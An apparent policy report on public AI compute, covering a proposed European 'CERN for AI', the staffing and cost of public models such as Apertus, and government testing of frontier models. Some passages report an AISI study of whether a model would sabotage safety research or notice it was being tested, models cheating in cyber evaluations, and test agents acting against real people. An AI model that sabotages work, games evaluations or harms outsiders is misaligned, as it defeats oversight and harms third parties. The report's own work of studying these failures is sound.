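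**Who can join.** A small group can decide faster and keep secrets better, but a larger one has more money and talent. The case for including Britain is especially strong because 55 percent of top AI talent is in the United States and the UK, according to a study cited by Reddel and Pataki. EFAI has only EU countries so far. CFG's list of first members leaves out the United States, which would bring chips and expertise but is home to the companies the laboratory is meant to balance. To have its full effect, an international safety project would need to include both the United States and China, and it would then have to assume that some of its staff report to rival governments.

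**Civilian or security control.** CERN's ban on military work made it easy for physicists from mutually hostile countries to collaborate. An AI laboratory near the frontier would find it much harder to stay civilian. Its models might find flaws in software that armies and power companies use, and foreign intelligence services would try to steal the models. CFG gives European security as a reason to build the laboratory.

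Security agencies are good at protecting secrets, so the laboratory should probably let them guard its model weights. But letting them direct the research would shrink the pool of foreign researchers the laboratory could hire, and the public would learn as little about the models as it does about a private company's. Any military use should require a separate vote by the member countries' board, and the result should be public.

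Reddel and Pataki call late delivery of infrastructure a chronic problem in the EU and recommend hiring someone from industry who has built large AI clusters. Britain's record shows how much the procurement process matters, since Isambard-AI took under two years and the Edinburgh supercomputer will have taken about five. EuroHPC JU's delays with the gigafactories suggest that a joint undertaking isn't automatically fast.

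A laboratory could rent computing power while it builds its own. If it spent CFG's €16 billion on three years of rent instead of buying, it would have about 360,000 H100-equivalents at $1.95 an hour each, and could start as soon as a cloud company had that many free. But it would get much less computing power for its money, and it would depend on a supplier. Renting for the first year and owning after that seems better than leaving expensive researchers without machines until 2029.

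### The case against building one

Many critics think a public laboratory would arrive too late. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) attributes that November 30 estimate to the EU's envoy for industrial AI strategy. The envoy was mainly asking for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment, so the deadline isn't specifically for a laboratory. But if it is roughly right, EFAI will open with six to twelve months left.

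Petropoulos and colleagues answered an earlier version of this objection by pointing to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had built a strong model with relatively few resources. They wrote that progress had come to depend less on imitating human data and more on trial-and-error training and longer reasoning, which gave newcomers a chance. That was a fair point in early 2025, but the labs have since spent enormous sums on those same methods, and Meta, with about a million H100-equivalents, shows that having plenty of chips doesn't guarantee a place among the leading labs. DeepSeek's example also supports their argument less once companies withhold their best models.

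A public laboratory could try to lead in safety rather than capability. Reddel and Pataki argue that companies invest far more in making models capable than in making them safe, so a public institution could overtake them on safety quite soon. This is plausible for research on how models work internally, where a two-year-old model is often good enough, but less convincing for research on dangers that appear only in the newest systems.

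Other estimates of what Europe needs are larger still. A group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 percent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year*). Their plan, *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), says it took no money or direction from companies, governments or EU institutions. Fifteen percent of the capacity that was probably running at the end of 2025 would be 2.4 million H100-equivalents, and world capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year. Private data centers would count toward such a target, so Europe could meet it and still have no public laboratory.

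Some people who worry about AI safety are concerned that the laboratory would succeed, because another developer near the frontier would give the existing ones another reason to hurry. This is a particular difficulty for the Commission, which now backs a new laboratory for frontier research even though von der Leyen called for pacing frontier models in September (Euronews, *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models*, 2026).

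CFG replies that a public institution avoids the competitive pressure that pushes companies to cut corners. I don't find this fully convincing, because governments race too, and CFG's own case for the project rests partly on Europe falling behind the United States and China. But a laboratory two years behind would hardly speed up OpenAI, so the objection applies only to a laboratory with much more funding than anyone has provided. Its founders could limit the risk by committing it not to train anything more capable than the best existing models unless its members voted for it.

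A related objection about power is that a government with its own frontier model could use it to watch or manipulate its citizens, and voters may find an agency as hard to inspect as a company. CFG's laboratory would be one developer among several, with many governments on its board. Some proposals would instead create a monopoly deliberately. The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, would be the only body in the world allowed to develop the most advanced AI. This would end the race if every country complied, but it would also remove every competitor that might expose the consortium's mistakes.

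Even without a monopoly, CFG's safeguards look weak, because the two expert boards can only advise. It would help if the boards had to publish their advice before each large training run or release, and if the members needed more than a simple majority to reject it.

The CERN comparison can be challenged because no company was trying to find the Higgs boson first. CERN didn't have to outbid commercial rivals for accelerator parts or physicists, and it lost nothing by being slow, since the Higgs could still have been discovered ten years later. But an AI model released two years late has to compete with better ones that people already use. Hoos and Irgens are right that postwar Europe was losing scientists to the United States, just as Europe is losing AI researchers now. That supports pooling money and talent, but it doesn't show that a public laboratory could keep up with companies that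 spend tens of billions of dollars a year.

Public AI's "Airbus for AI" is a better comparison in this respect, because Airbus faced a powerful commercial rival, Boeing, and European governments supported it until it could compete. But Airbus took about three decades to deliver as many aircraft as Boeing, and aircraft designs stay on the market far longer than AI models.

Still other critics would rather have inspectors than another laboratory. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations to weapons. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested a similar agency for superintelligent AI. Governments would agree on a threshold of computing power or ability. Developers above it would declare their data centers and models, and an international agency would inspect them and test whether they met safety standards.

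Inspection is the more direct remedy for withheld models, since only an inspector can find out what a company has built. It also needs far fewer chips.

The agency would be harder to arrange, however. A model is a file that someone can copy in minutes, so it is harder to track than uranium, which instruments can detect. Inspectors can count the chips in a data center, but they can't tell from the count whether those chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. The agency would also need the consent of the countries where the frontier labs are, above all the United States and China, whereas seven European countries could start EFAI without anyone else's permission. Even the IAEA works only where governments let it in, and North Korea expelled its inspectors in 2002.

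Governments could have both a public laboratory and an inspection agency. The agency would need staff who know from experience how developers train large models and where problems can go unnoticed. Few people outside the companies have that experience. A public laboratory would be a good place to get it, even if the laboratory were well behind the frontier.

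## Hiring the people to build models on public machines

A government can buy chips, but most of the people who have trained a large model work for the companies it wants to counterbalance. Several public teams have still built one. The best-documented case is Apertus, a language model that two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing center CSCS released in September 2025. Its weights, code and training data are all publicly available.

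### The jobs in a large training run

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) advise governments deciding whether to train their own model. Some of these researchers worked on Apertus or on SEA-LION, Singapore's models for Southeast Asian languages. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes the Apertus project from the perspective of the engineers who kept the machine running. Together, the papers describe about six kinds of work, though one person in a small team may do several.

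| Job | What it involves | Example from a public model |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster engineering | Keeping thousands of chips working as one machine | CSCS patched an Nvidia driver to get around a Linux bug that kept crashing Apertus runs |
| Data | Collecting, filtering and mixing text | SEA-LION's builders did field interviews, because little about rural farming was online |
| Pre-training | Choosing a design, starting the run and correcting it | The Apertus team tried out design changes on small models and made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient |
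| Reinforcement learning | Letting the model attempt tasks and rewarding good answers | CSCS found and fixed a fault in the software that made large runs fail |
| Evaluation | Measuring what the model can do | SEA-LION's builders had to write new tests for Lao and Khmer |
| Security | Attacking the model to find misuse, and protecting the systems around it | The Apertus team tested its model for harmful answers |

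Cluster engineering is easy to underestimate because many faults show up only at full size. If a fault has a small chance p of hitting any one node (a computer with four chips, in this case), then on n nodes

chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The reinforcement learning fault occasionally made two programs on the same node pick the same network port. At small scale this happened about 0.6 percent of the time, so a researcher testing on one node would probably never have seen it. On 256 nodes the formula gives a 79 percent chance of a collision, close to the 78 percent that Coles and colleagues report.

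Meta had hardware problems when it trained Llama 3 405B. The run was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and someone had to be ready to respond each time.

Some of the Swiss team's problems had little to do with AI. Its web crawlers sent so many requests that internet providers mistook them for a cyberattack, a mistake that could have cut off every other scientist at CSCS. A storm also knocked out the lake-water cooling.

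*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 102 people involved: a core team of 17, another 70 contributors, 12 advisors and 3 leads. Thirteen of the contributors worked at CSCS. Engineers from Nvidia and from HPE, which supplied the machine, also helped. The list counts a student who prepared one dataset the same as an engineer who watched the run for months, so the full-time equivalent was certainly much lower than 102, though probably higher than 17. The staff of about 30 that NAIRR's operations center can afford would have trouble doing this on top of their normal work.

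### What governments pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best test of whether a government can hire people to build models. It competes for many of the same candidates, though it doesn't build models itself.

In its early days, the AI Security Institute described itself as "a startup in government" with over 30 technical staff, some of them senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By March 2026 it had about 200 staff, about 100 of them technical experts, according to Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026). These numbers are approximate because they come from a secondhand summary of an interview with the institute's chief scientist.

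AISI recruited staff partly by supplementing civil service pay. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, a copy of a 2025 AISI job advertisement, lists total pay of £125,000 to £145,000. The base salary is £68,770, and the rest is a "technical talent allowance", which at the top of the range is larger than the base salary.

That is very good pay for a British civil servant, and at about $193,000 it is also close to the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale, which is just under $200,000. But research posts at OpenAI and Anthropic have commonly offered base salaries above $300,000, plus shares. Lu and colleagues compare packages for the most sought-after engineers to those of professional athletes. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, which no public body will match.

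The EU has less flexibility over pay. Joint undertakings such as EuroHPC JU hire under the EU's common staff rules, so a "CERN for AI" with the same legal form would probably need an exemption to offer an allowance like AISI's.

A large public laboratory could afford to pay more if its rules allowed it. Hiring 100 senior people at $1 million a year each would take less than 1 percent of the yearly budget in the Centre for Future Generations' plan. The obstacle there would be political, since few ministers want to defend paying a public employee several times what the prime minister earns. For EFAI, the new European laboratory, the obstacle would be money, because the same salaries would take more than half of the €160 million a year it expects from its private partners.

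Public bodies can also offer things that companies can't. The AI Security Institute's June 2026 advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, promises "direct lines to No. 10" and work with both frontier developers and governments. Early access to the labs' best models is another attraction for people who want to study them. In SATW's *Compliant by design*, Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich says that one purpose of the Swiss model Apertus is to train specialists, because few students anywhere get to work on a modern model of this size.

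Security rules also make hiring harder. Applicants for the 2025 AISI post needed a security clearance, which required at least two years of residence in the UK. A body that guards dangerous information has good reason to ask for this, but the requirement excludes most researchers who live abroad.

Fellowships can widen the hiring pool a little. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* describes the Astra Fellowship, which the Constellation Institute runs to ease hiring bottlenecks in AI safety. Its manager, Wallich, also helped develop AISI training that has reached over 400 civil servants. These courses help officials seek and use technical advice, but they won't train engineers to run compute clusters. Wallich warns that public-sector AI safety teams grow more slowly than private AI research.

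Headcount also leaves out how long people stay. Lu and colleagues think that losing one lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or years. A tester who leaves after 18 months has usually finished something useful, but a public laboratory can't easily replace the designer of a training run partway through it. An auditor should therefore ask how many senior technical staff the laboratory has and what share of them leave each year.

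### What public teams have trained

Apertus was trained on Alps, a CSCS supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, nearly twice as many as Isambard-AI. The larger of its two versions has 70 billion parameters and took about three months to train on up to 4,096 chips. That training used over 6 million GPU-hours, about a quarter of the idealized Llama-sized run. CSCS could give one team 38 percent of the chips because its software lets engineers move nodes from one group of scientists to another. None of the published routes into NAIRR or the UK's AIRR allows anything similar.

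At $2 an hour, the computing time was worth about $12 million. If all 102 people had worked on Apertus full time for eight months at AISI's top rate, their pay would have come to about $13 million. They did not all work on those terms, but a government that budgets only for chips could still leave out a large part of the cost.

Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus in its products, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it launched (Ibrahim, *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026). He is only one user, but the test scores below make his estimate believable.

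**Olmo 3** comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American nonprofit with support from NSF. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), training and evaluating the 32-billion-parameter version took 56 days on 1,024 H100s, or 1.38 million GPU-hours, at a cost of about $2.75 million. That figure excludes the government's contribution of computing time on Frontier, the Energy Department's supercomputer at Oak Ridge. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Ai2 used 4.9 million GPU-hours there to generate artificial training text. Frontier's AMD chips are not directly comparable with H100s, but this is more than three times as many hours as all the final Olmo 3 runs combined.

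The resulting model is impressive for its size. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that an updated version, Olmo 3.1, does about as well on several tests as xAI's Grok 4, which is nearly 90 times larger. But the comparison covers only those tests, and Grok 4 was already a few months old when Olmo 3.1 came out at the end of 2025. Stanford HAI also credits the result to careful pruning and selection of data "alone," which can't be quite right, because Ai2 also used artificial text and weeks of reinforcement learning. After the first release, it ran one reinforcement learning job for another 21 days on 224 GPUs.

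**OpenEuroLLM** is an EU-funded project of 20 research institutions and companies, according to AI Sweden's *OpenEuroLLM takes the next step for European AI sovereignty* (2026). It has started slowly: after its first year, the models that OpenEuroLLM (2026) described were 2-billion-parameter experiments, and an 8-billion-parameter model was still to come. The project has time on four EuroHPC supercomputers but expects to need more. Experiments are a sensible way to begin, and Apertus had too little time for them. But a consortium of 20 members that has to divide its work among four machines will find it hard to move quickly.

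**BLOOM** is the oldest of these models. BigScience, a volunteer collaboration of more than a thousand researchers, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. It has 176 billion parameters, about as many as OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out two years earlier. Lu and colleagues report that training used 433,196 kilowatt-hours, which at 400 watts a chip is 1.08 million A100-hours, or about 340,000 H100-hours. BigScience adapted the model to follow instructions but never trained a larger successor.

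| Model | Released | Chips | GPU-hours for training | Share of the 23-million-hour run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 384 A100s | 1.08 million | 1.5% |
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | Up to 4,096 GH200s | 6 million | 26% |
| Olmo 3 32B | Late 2025 | 1,024 H100s | 1.38 million | 6% |

Other public bodies have chosen to adapt existing models rather than train their own from scratch. Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models itself, mainly to learn how, and then switched to adapting companies' open-weight models. SEA-LION's builders judged that full pre-training had become impractical for a government team with limited text it could legally use. Adapting a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took about 76,000 GPU-hours, roughly an eightieth of what Apertus needed. In July 2026, the European Commission's translation service built a model for EU institutions on Mixtral, an open model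 from the French company Mistral, according to Slator.

Adapting a published model is the better choice for most governments that want a useful model in their own languages. But it depends on companies continuing to publish good weights, and it gives a team no practice in the part of the work that is hardest to learn.

### What held these models back

Apertus is unusually easy to compare with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which came out nine months earlier and has the same number of parameters. Both models were trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), and Meta used about 7 million GPU-hours. If computing power for the final training run were the main limit on performance, the two models should have scored about the same.

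| Test | Apertus 70B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6% | 87.5% |
| Mathematics (Hendrycks Math) | 30.8% | 60.3% |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | 30.6% | 59.6% |
| Cultural knowledge, average of five tests | 61.5% | 69.6% |

These are the Apertus team's own results, so they are unlikely to be unfair to Apertus. DeepSeek's V3, which came out around the same time as Llama 3.3, is an even clearer example. It is stronger than both models, yet DeepSeek trained it in 2.8 million GPU-hours, less than half of what Apertus took. V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic at 8-bit precision. Both choices save a lot of computing power, but only if the team knows how to make them work.

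Data explains part of the gap. The Apertus team used only openly available text and removed pages, even from older collections, if the website had asked AI crawlers to stay away by January 2025. The team also deliberately included about 40 percent non-English text, so the model was trained on less English than Llama was. This helped with some tasks, such as translating between German and Romansh, a small Swiss language, which Apertus does better than Llama 3.3. But data rules can't explain all of the gap, because Ai2's earlier OLMo 2, another fully open model with fewer than half the parameters, beat Apertus on the Apertus team's averages for knowledge, reasoning, and coding and mathematics.

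Training after the main run probably matters more for the mathematics and coding scores. Hernández-Cano and colleagues point out that most of the models they compared had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with answers a computer can check, but Apertus hadn't yet, at least partly because the team lacked time and skilled people. The software for such training was immature, and CSCS engineers had to do a lot of work to fix its faults at large scale.

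A shortage of chips did hurt Apertus's experiments, rather than its final run. Swisscom (2025), a telecom company that helped pay for the project, reports that CSCS devoted over 10 million GPU-hours to Apertus and a group of more specialized models. The 6 million hours for the largest model were therefore about 60 percent of the total, compared with about 10 percent at OpenAI in 2024. Unlike Meta, which could try many recipes before committing to one, the Swiss team mostly had to get its recipe right the first time.

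Funding for Apertus has been limited but steady enough to produce a second version. In July 2026, CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5, which handles images and sound and reasons better. The team plans version 2.0 for 2027. The next round of training has CHF 20 million (about $25 million) in federal funding, according to Swissinfo's *Fact and fiction about the Swiss AI model Apertus*, but the project will need new sources after that.

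Public compute programs need continuity in their staff as well as their machines. An engineer who has spent a year learning why runs on Alps fail is far more useful in the second year, but will leave if the job might not last into a third. Lu and colleagues call the disadvantage of starting late "capability debt". A country that waits can buy cheaper chips, but it will have no one who has already learned from the mistakes. BLOOM shows how a public effort can build up this experience and then lose it all at once when volunteers return to their jobs.

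A country with a machine like Alps therefore has enough chips to build a sound model a year or two behind the best, and its scarcest resource is an experienced, permanent team. Getting within months of the frontier takes so many experiments that chips become the main limit again. Apertus's leaders aren't trying to get that close. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich says Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies."

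### How much model-building has left the universities

A public program would normally look to universities for people to build its models, but universities now build very few leading models themselves. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's list of notable models, counts 87 from industry in 2025, one from academia, and five from joint projects between the two. Industry's share has grown steadily over the past decade, to 91.6 percent.

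The count makes universities look a little weaker than they are. Epoch AI selects the models by hand, using criteria such as state-of-the-art results or many citations, and a model that is a year behind rarely qualifies. Stanford HAI's list of organizations for 2025 includes neither ETH Zurich nor EPFL, so Apertus probably wasn't counted. But a public program that wants to stay near the frontier needs people who have worked on frontier models, so the count is still the right measure for hiring.

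Learning from published work has become harder too. Developers of 80 of the 95 notable models in 2025 didn't release their training code, and only four made it open source. Much of what a new team needs to learn is known only to people at the labs.

The number of new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada rose 22 percent between 2022 and 2024, and the additional graduates went into academia instead of industry, according to an unofficial summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (2026). Stanford HAI also finds that 89 percent fewer AI researchers and developers now move to the United States than in 2017, which may make it easier for other governments to keep their own researchers. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers per person, which is probably one reason both have built public models.

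A new computer science PhD cannot yet run a training job on 4,000 chips. Lu and colleagues call people with experience in large-scale pre-training "extremely scarce," and people gain that experience mainly by doing the work. Each Apertus-sized run therefore prepares some of the staff for the next one, provided there is another run and private labs don't hire them first.

### Whether AI can do the work instead

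AI agents can now write most of the code that such a team needs. Several of the Swiss engineers' tasks look well suited to an agent, such as writing custom chip code for one part of the model, searching logs for the causes of slowdowns, and trying many combinations of software versions until one worked. A team with good agents could probably repeat Apertus with far fewer people.

Agents save less time where the delay had causes other than writing code. Building one software package for reinforcement learning could take eight to ten hours, however quickly someone had written the code. Many faults appeared only when software ran on thousands of chips at once, so an agent would need those chips to find them, while other scientists waited. Some faults were in Nvidia's drivers, and Nvidia had to correct them. Somebody with authority still has to decide which websites' restrictions on data use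 to respect, or whether to stop a run that has already cost $5 million.

Agents also help the labs, which have better ones. Suppose a public team of 100 uses publicly available agents that double its output, while a lab with 1,000 researchers uses unreleased models that quadruple its own. The public team does the work of 200 people and the lab does the work of 4,000. The public team can build a better model than before, but the lab's advantage has grown from tenfold to twentyfold.

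Terms of use are another obstacle, because OpenAI and Anthropic have generally forbidden customers to use their models to develop competing ones. A public laboratory might have to negotiate an exception or use somewhat weaker open-weight agents.

Even with the labs' permission, a public team would need a lot of computing power to run its agents, because each one uses inference compute for as long as it works. A lab can run thousands of them day and night. As AI does more of the research, a shortage of chips will limit public programs more than a shortage of people, and they are further behind on chips. A government that wants agents to make up for a small staff should reserve part of its machine for them from the start, or include the money for renting agents in its staff budget.

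## Using public compute as a check without matching the frontier

A public body needs far fewer chips to test or study a model than to build one near the frontier. It can also study open-weight models without anyone's permission. But buying chips doesn't give a government the weights of a private model, so the most direct checks on frontier labs also require the labs' consent or a law.

### Testing models already on sale

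A tester can examine a lab's commercial model without owning the chips to run it. The model runs on the lab's servers, and the tester pays for the tokens the model reads and writes. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that one attempt at attacking a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a budget of 100 million tokens.

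A small token budget can make a strong model look weak. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of the cyber tasks that a model completes 80 percent of the time, in hours of skilled human work. For the newest models, the answer was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The most a test can cost is

maximum cost = tasks × attempts × tokens per attempt × price per token.

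At the Opus price, running 70 tasks with five attempts each costs at most $740 on the smaller budget and about $15,000 on the larger one. AISI finds that a task that takes a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens, and that a week's work can take billions. Running a hundred tasks of that length, with ten attempts each and a billion tokens per attempt, would cost $850,000. A public tester can afford this, though probably not for every model and every danger. More tokens also don't always help, and on a health benchmark every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

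Ordinary customers get a model with its safeguards on, so they can't measure what it would do if someone bypassed those safeguards. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI, the US government's testing center, versions with reduced or no safeguards. Fully testing even a released model therefore requires an agreement with the company.

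If a lab stops selling its best model, outsiders can still test the weaker ones. Those results show the minimum the lab is capable of, but not how much more its best model can do.

### Testing models before release

Public institutes have tested unreleased models many times. The British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in late 2024, according to AISI. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models. NIST doesn't name those models, but these evaluations are the closest known case of a public body checking withheld models. When Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States that got to test it, and it published its findings six days after the announcement (The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking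 in AI* (2026)).

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes one such test, which examined whether an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research if a lab used it as a research assistant. A second model simulated the lab's users and software, and each task gave the snapshot chances to do poor work on purpose. The researchers found no sabotage by the snapshot or by three other models. They warn that a model might sabotage work only when it was confident that nobody would catch it. When the snapshot reasoned before answering, it mentioned in 17 percent of cases that it might be in a test. Anthropic let the researchers read its models' full reasoning, but they didn't have the full reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.

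The snapshot probably ran on Anthropic's machines. The team had to use the released Opus 4.5 for one comparison because of "availability issues" with the snapshot, which would have been unlikely if the team had its own copy of the weights. CAISI's agreements also cover testing in classified environments, but NIST doesn't say who owns the computers there.

Companies sometimes install closed models on public machines. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network, was running OpenAI's o3. The laboratory wanted the model, which OpenAI had already released, for national security research. Testers could use the same arrangement, which would make it harder for the company to watch their tests or cut them off halfway. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* calls for common rules for secure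 access, which would make such arrangements easier to repeat.

Voluntary access can stop suddenly. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and for the first time left the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra shortly before. Later that month, the White House asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A US official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

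The US government reversed the request 17 days after it became public. By then, Mythos 5.1 had been in use for almost six weeks. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident of testing the latest models, but said of relying on another country's technology that "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

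*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex says such an institute "has no teeth" and wants mandatory testing (The Next Web, *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). Parliament also can't easily judge how well the voluntary system works. When asked in January which labs had given AISI early access, Narayan replied that the government gives no running commentary on models being tested (Parallel Parliament).

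A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would have little power over a model that an American company used only internally. The strongest right of access would have to come from the US federal government or from California. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, and its GovOps agency has already recommended mandatory testing.

The timing of access also matters. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing a model. If evaluators get access only in the last weeks before release, the company may already have used the model internally for months, and evaluators may never test a model that isn't scheduled for release.

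A public tester also has to run its tests safely. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organizations. It paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor tests as they ran (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A new public tester should budget for these safeguards before it asks a lab for a dangerous model.

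### Safety research on open-weight models

Researchers who want to see how a model works inside, or retrain it to see whether its safeguards survive, need the weights. With an open-weight model they need only chips. The memory for the weights is

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, so at one byte each it needs 671 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so running the model takes at least nine chips, which in practice means two servers with eight chips each. Retraining it takes several times as much memory. The Hubble project, which trained its own smaller models, used 64 older chips, so a few dozen modern ones would be enough for many projects.

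For example, in October 2026 AISI published a study of whether developers can make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from the training data. The method worked, but further training could undo it (AISI). An outside customer of a closed model can't run that kind of experiment.

This research would continue even if the labs withheld their best models. Findings about how models represent facts or hide information might well apply to the withheld models, but nobody outside the labs could confirm that. Dangers that first appear in the strongest systems would also be missing from the models on the public machine. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both closed, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen.

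### Reproducing companies' claims

A tester can check a published benchmark score without much compute, provided the company says how many tokens it allowed the model to use. In AISI's experiments, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering tests by about 25 percent, so a company could present gains from a higher limit as gains from a better model. Someone also has to check how the model got its answers, because AISI found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

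Claims about training are harder to check. To repeat a company's training run, a public team would need enough chips and the company's data and code, which most developers keep private. The team can still test a published method on small models, as the Swiss Apertus team did before its main run, and a machine the size of Britain's Isambard-AI could run many such tests. But if a method fails on small models, the company can argue that it works at full scale.

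Nobody outside a company can reproduce its claims about a model it withholds. Outsiders can sometimes check what the model produced, such as a mathematical proof, but they can't tell how much people helped or what else the model can do.

### Building trailing models and running public services

A government can also train a public model that trails the frontier. Training Apertus, one such model, took about three months on up to 4,096 chips and required no lab's permission. The public can learn little about a lab's withheld model from a public one, but building a public model trains people who could inspect a lab competently, and researchers can read its training data. They would also still have the model if companies stopped publishing weights.

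Public services mostly need inference. If 100,000 officials each used a million tokens per working day, largely through agents, the bill would be $46,000 a day, or about $10 million a year, with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that cost about $46 per 100 million tokens by AISI's estimate. If all that money paid for chips at $1.95 an hour during an eight-hour day, it would cover about 2,900 H100-equivalents, more than half of Isambard-AI. At the price of DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the same calculation gives about 75 H100-equivalents. Companies' prices differ from their costs, so the number of chips needed is uncertain, but it clearly depends a great deal on the choice of model.

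No lab could switch this service off, but the officials would still use weaker tools than the companies they regulate. The service would therefore make the government less dependent on the labs without checking what the labs do.

Somebody also has to test models before a hospital or power company relies on them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help set the requirements for domestic firms that would do this testing. Other national institutes already use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, and the new firms could build on it instead of writing their own.

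### The case that trailing is enough

Old AI capabilities quickly become cheap. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If that continued, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two. A public body with a modest budget could then do work on a wide scale that only rich companies can afford now.

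The 13-fold figure applies only to using models, not training them. Developers can reduce the cost of running a model by making it smaller and training it for longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter in open-weight language models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. Some of the saving in use may therefore come from spending more on training.

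Open-weight models have also stayed fairly close to the best closed models on sale.

| Published | Test | How far open-weight models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General ability, Epoch AI | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | General ability, Epoch AI | 4 months |
| July 2026 | Cyber tasks, AISI | 4–7 months |
| October 2026 | Cyber tasks, Epoch AI | 6–7 months |

AISI had measured a cyber gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap narrowed on its tests. Epoch AI's October figure comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has widened again. The general lag of four months equals about 8 points on Epoch AI's capability index, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

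A model half a year behind the frontier can still do serious security work. In a test Epoch AI published in October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes, for about $1,000 each. A public agency could run the same test on its own machines without telling an AI company which software it was worried about.

Lawfare's *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* goes further and argues that freely available models have undercut the case for withholding a dangerous one. The argument is persuasive for abilities that open models already have but weaker for the newest ones, since AISI cautioned that its July result didn't predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's jump. Public bodies also need companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek to keep publishing new models, since a fixed model falls further behind every month.

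### Why a lag of months may matter

The same delay can hide a larger difference in ability when progress is fast. If the length of task that the best models can complete keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time).

If a follower stays six and a half months behind the leading model, the gap in capability widens as progress speeds up. AISI estimated, using small token budgets, that the length of cyber tasks models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the leading model can handle tasks about 2.6 times as long as the follower can. The trend over the past year was about 60 percent steeper with large token budgets. If that shortened the doubling time to 2.9 months, the ratio would be 4.7. If AI sped up AI research until task lengths doubled every month, the ratio would be about 90.

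Nobody outside the labs knows whether anything like that is happening. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports a monthly doubling in OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, but that doesn't measure how much faster their research goes. If a lab withheld its best model, outsiders would also lack the best evidence of how fast the lab was moving.

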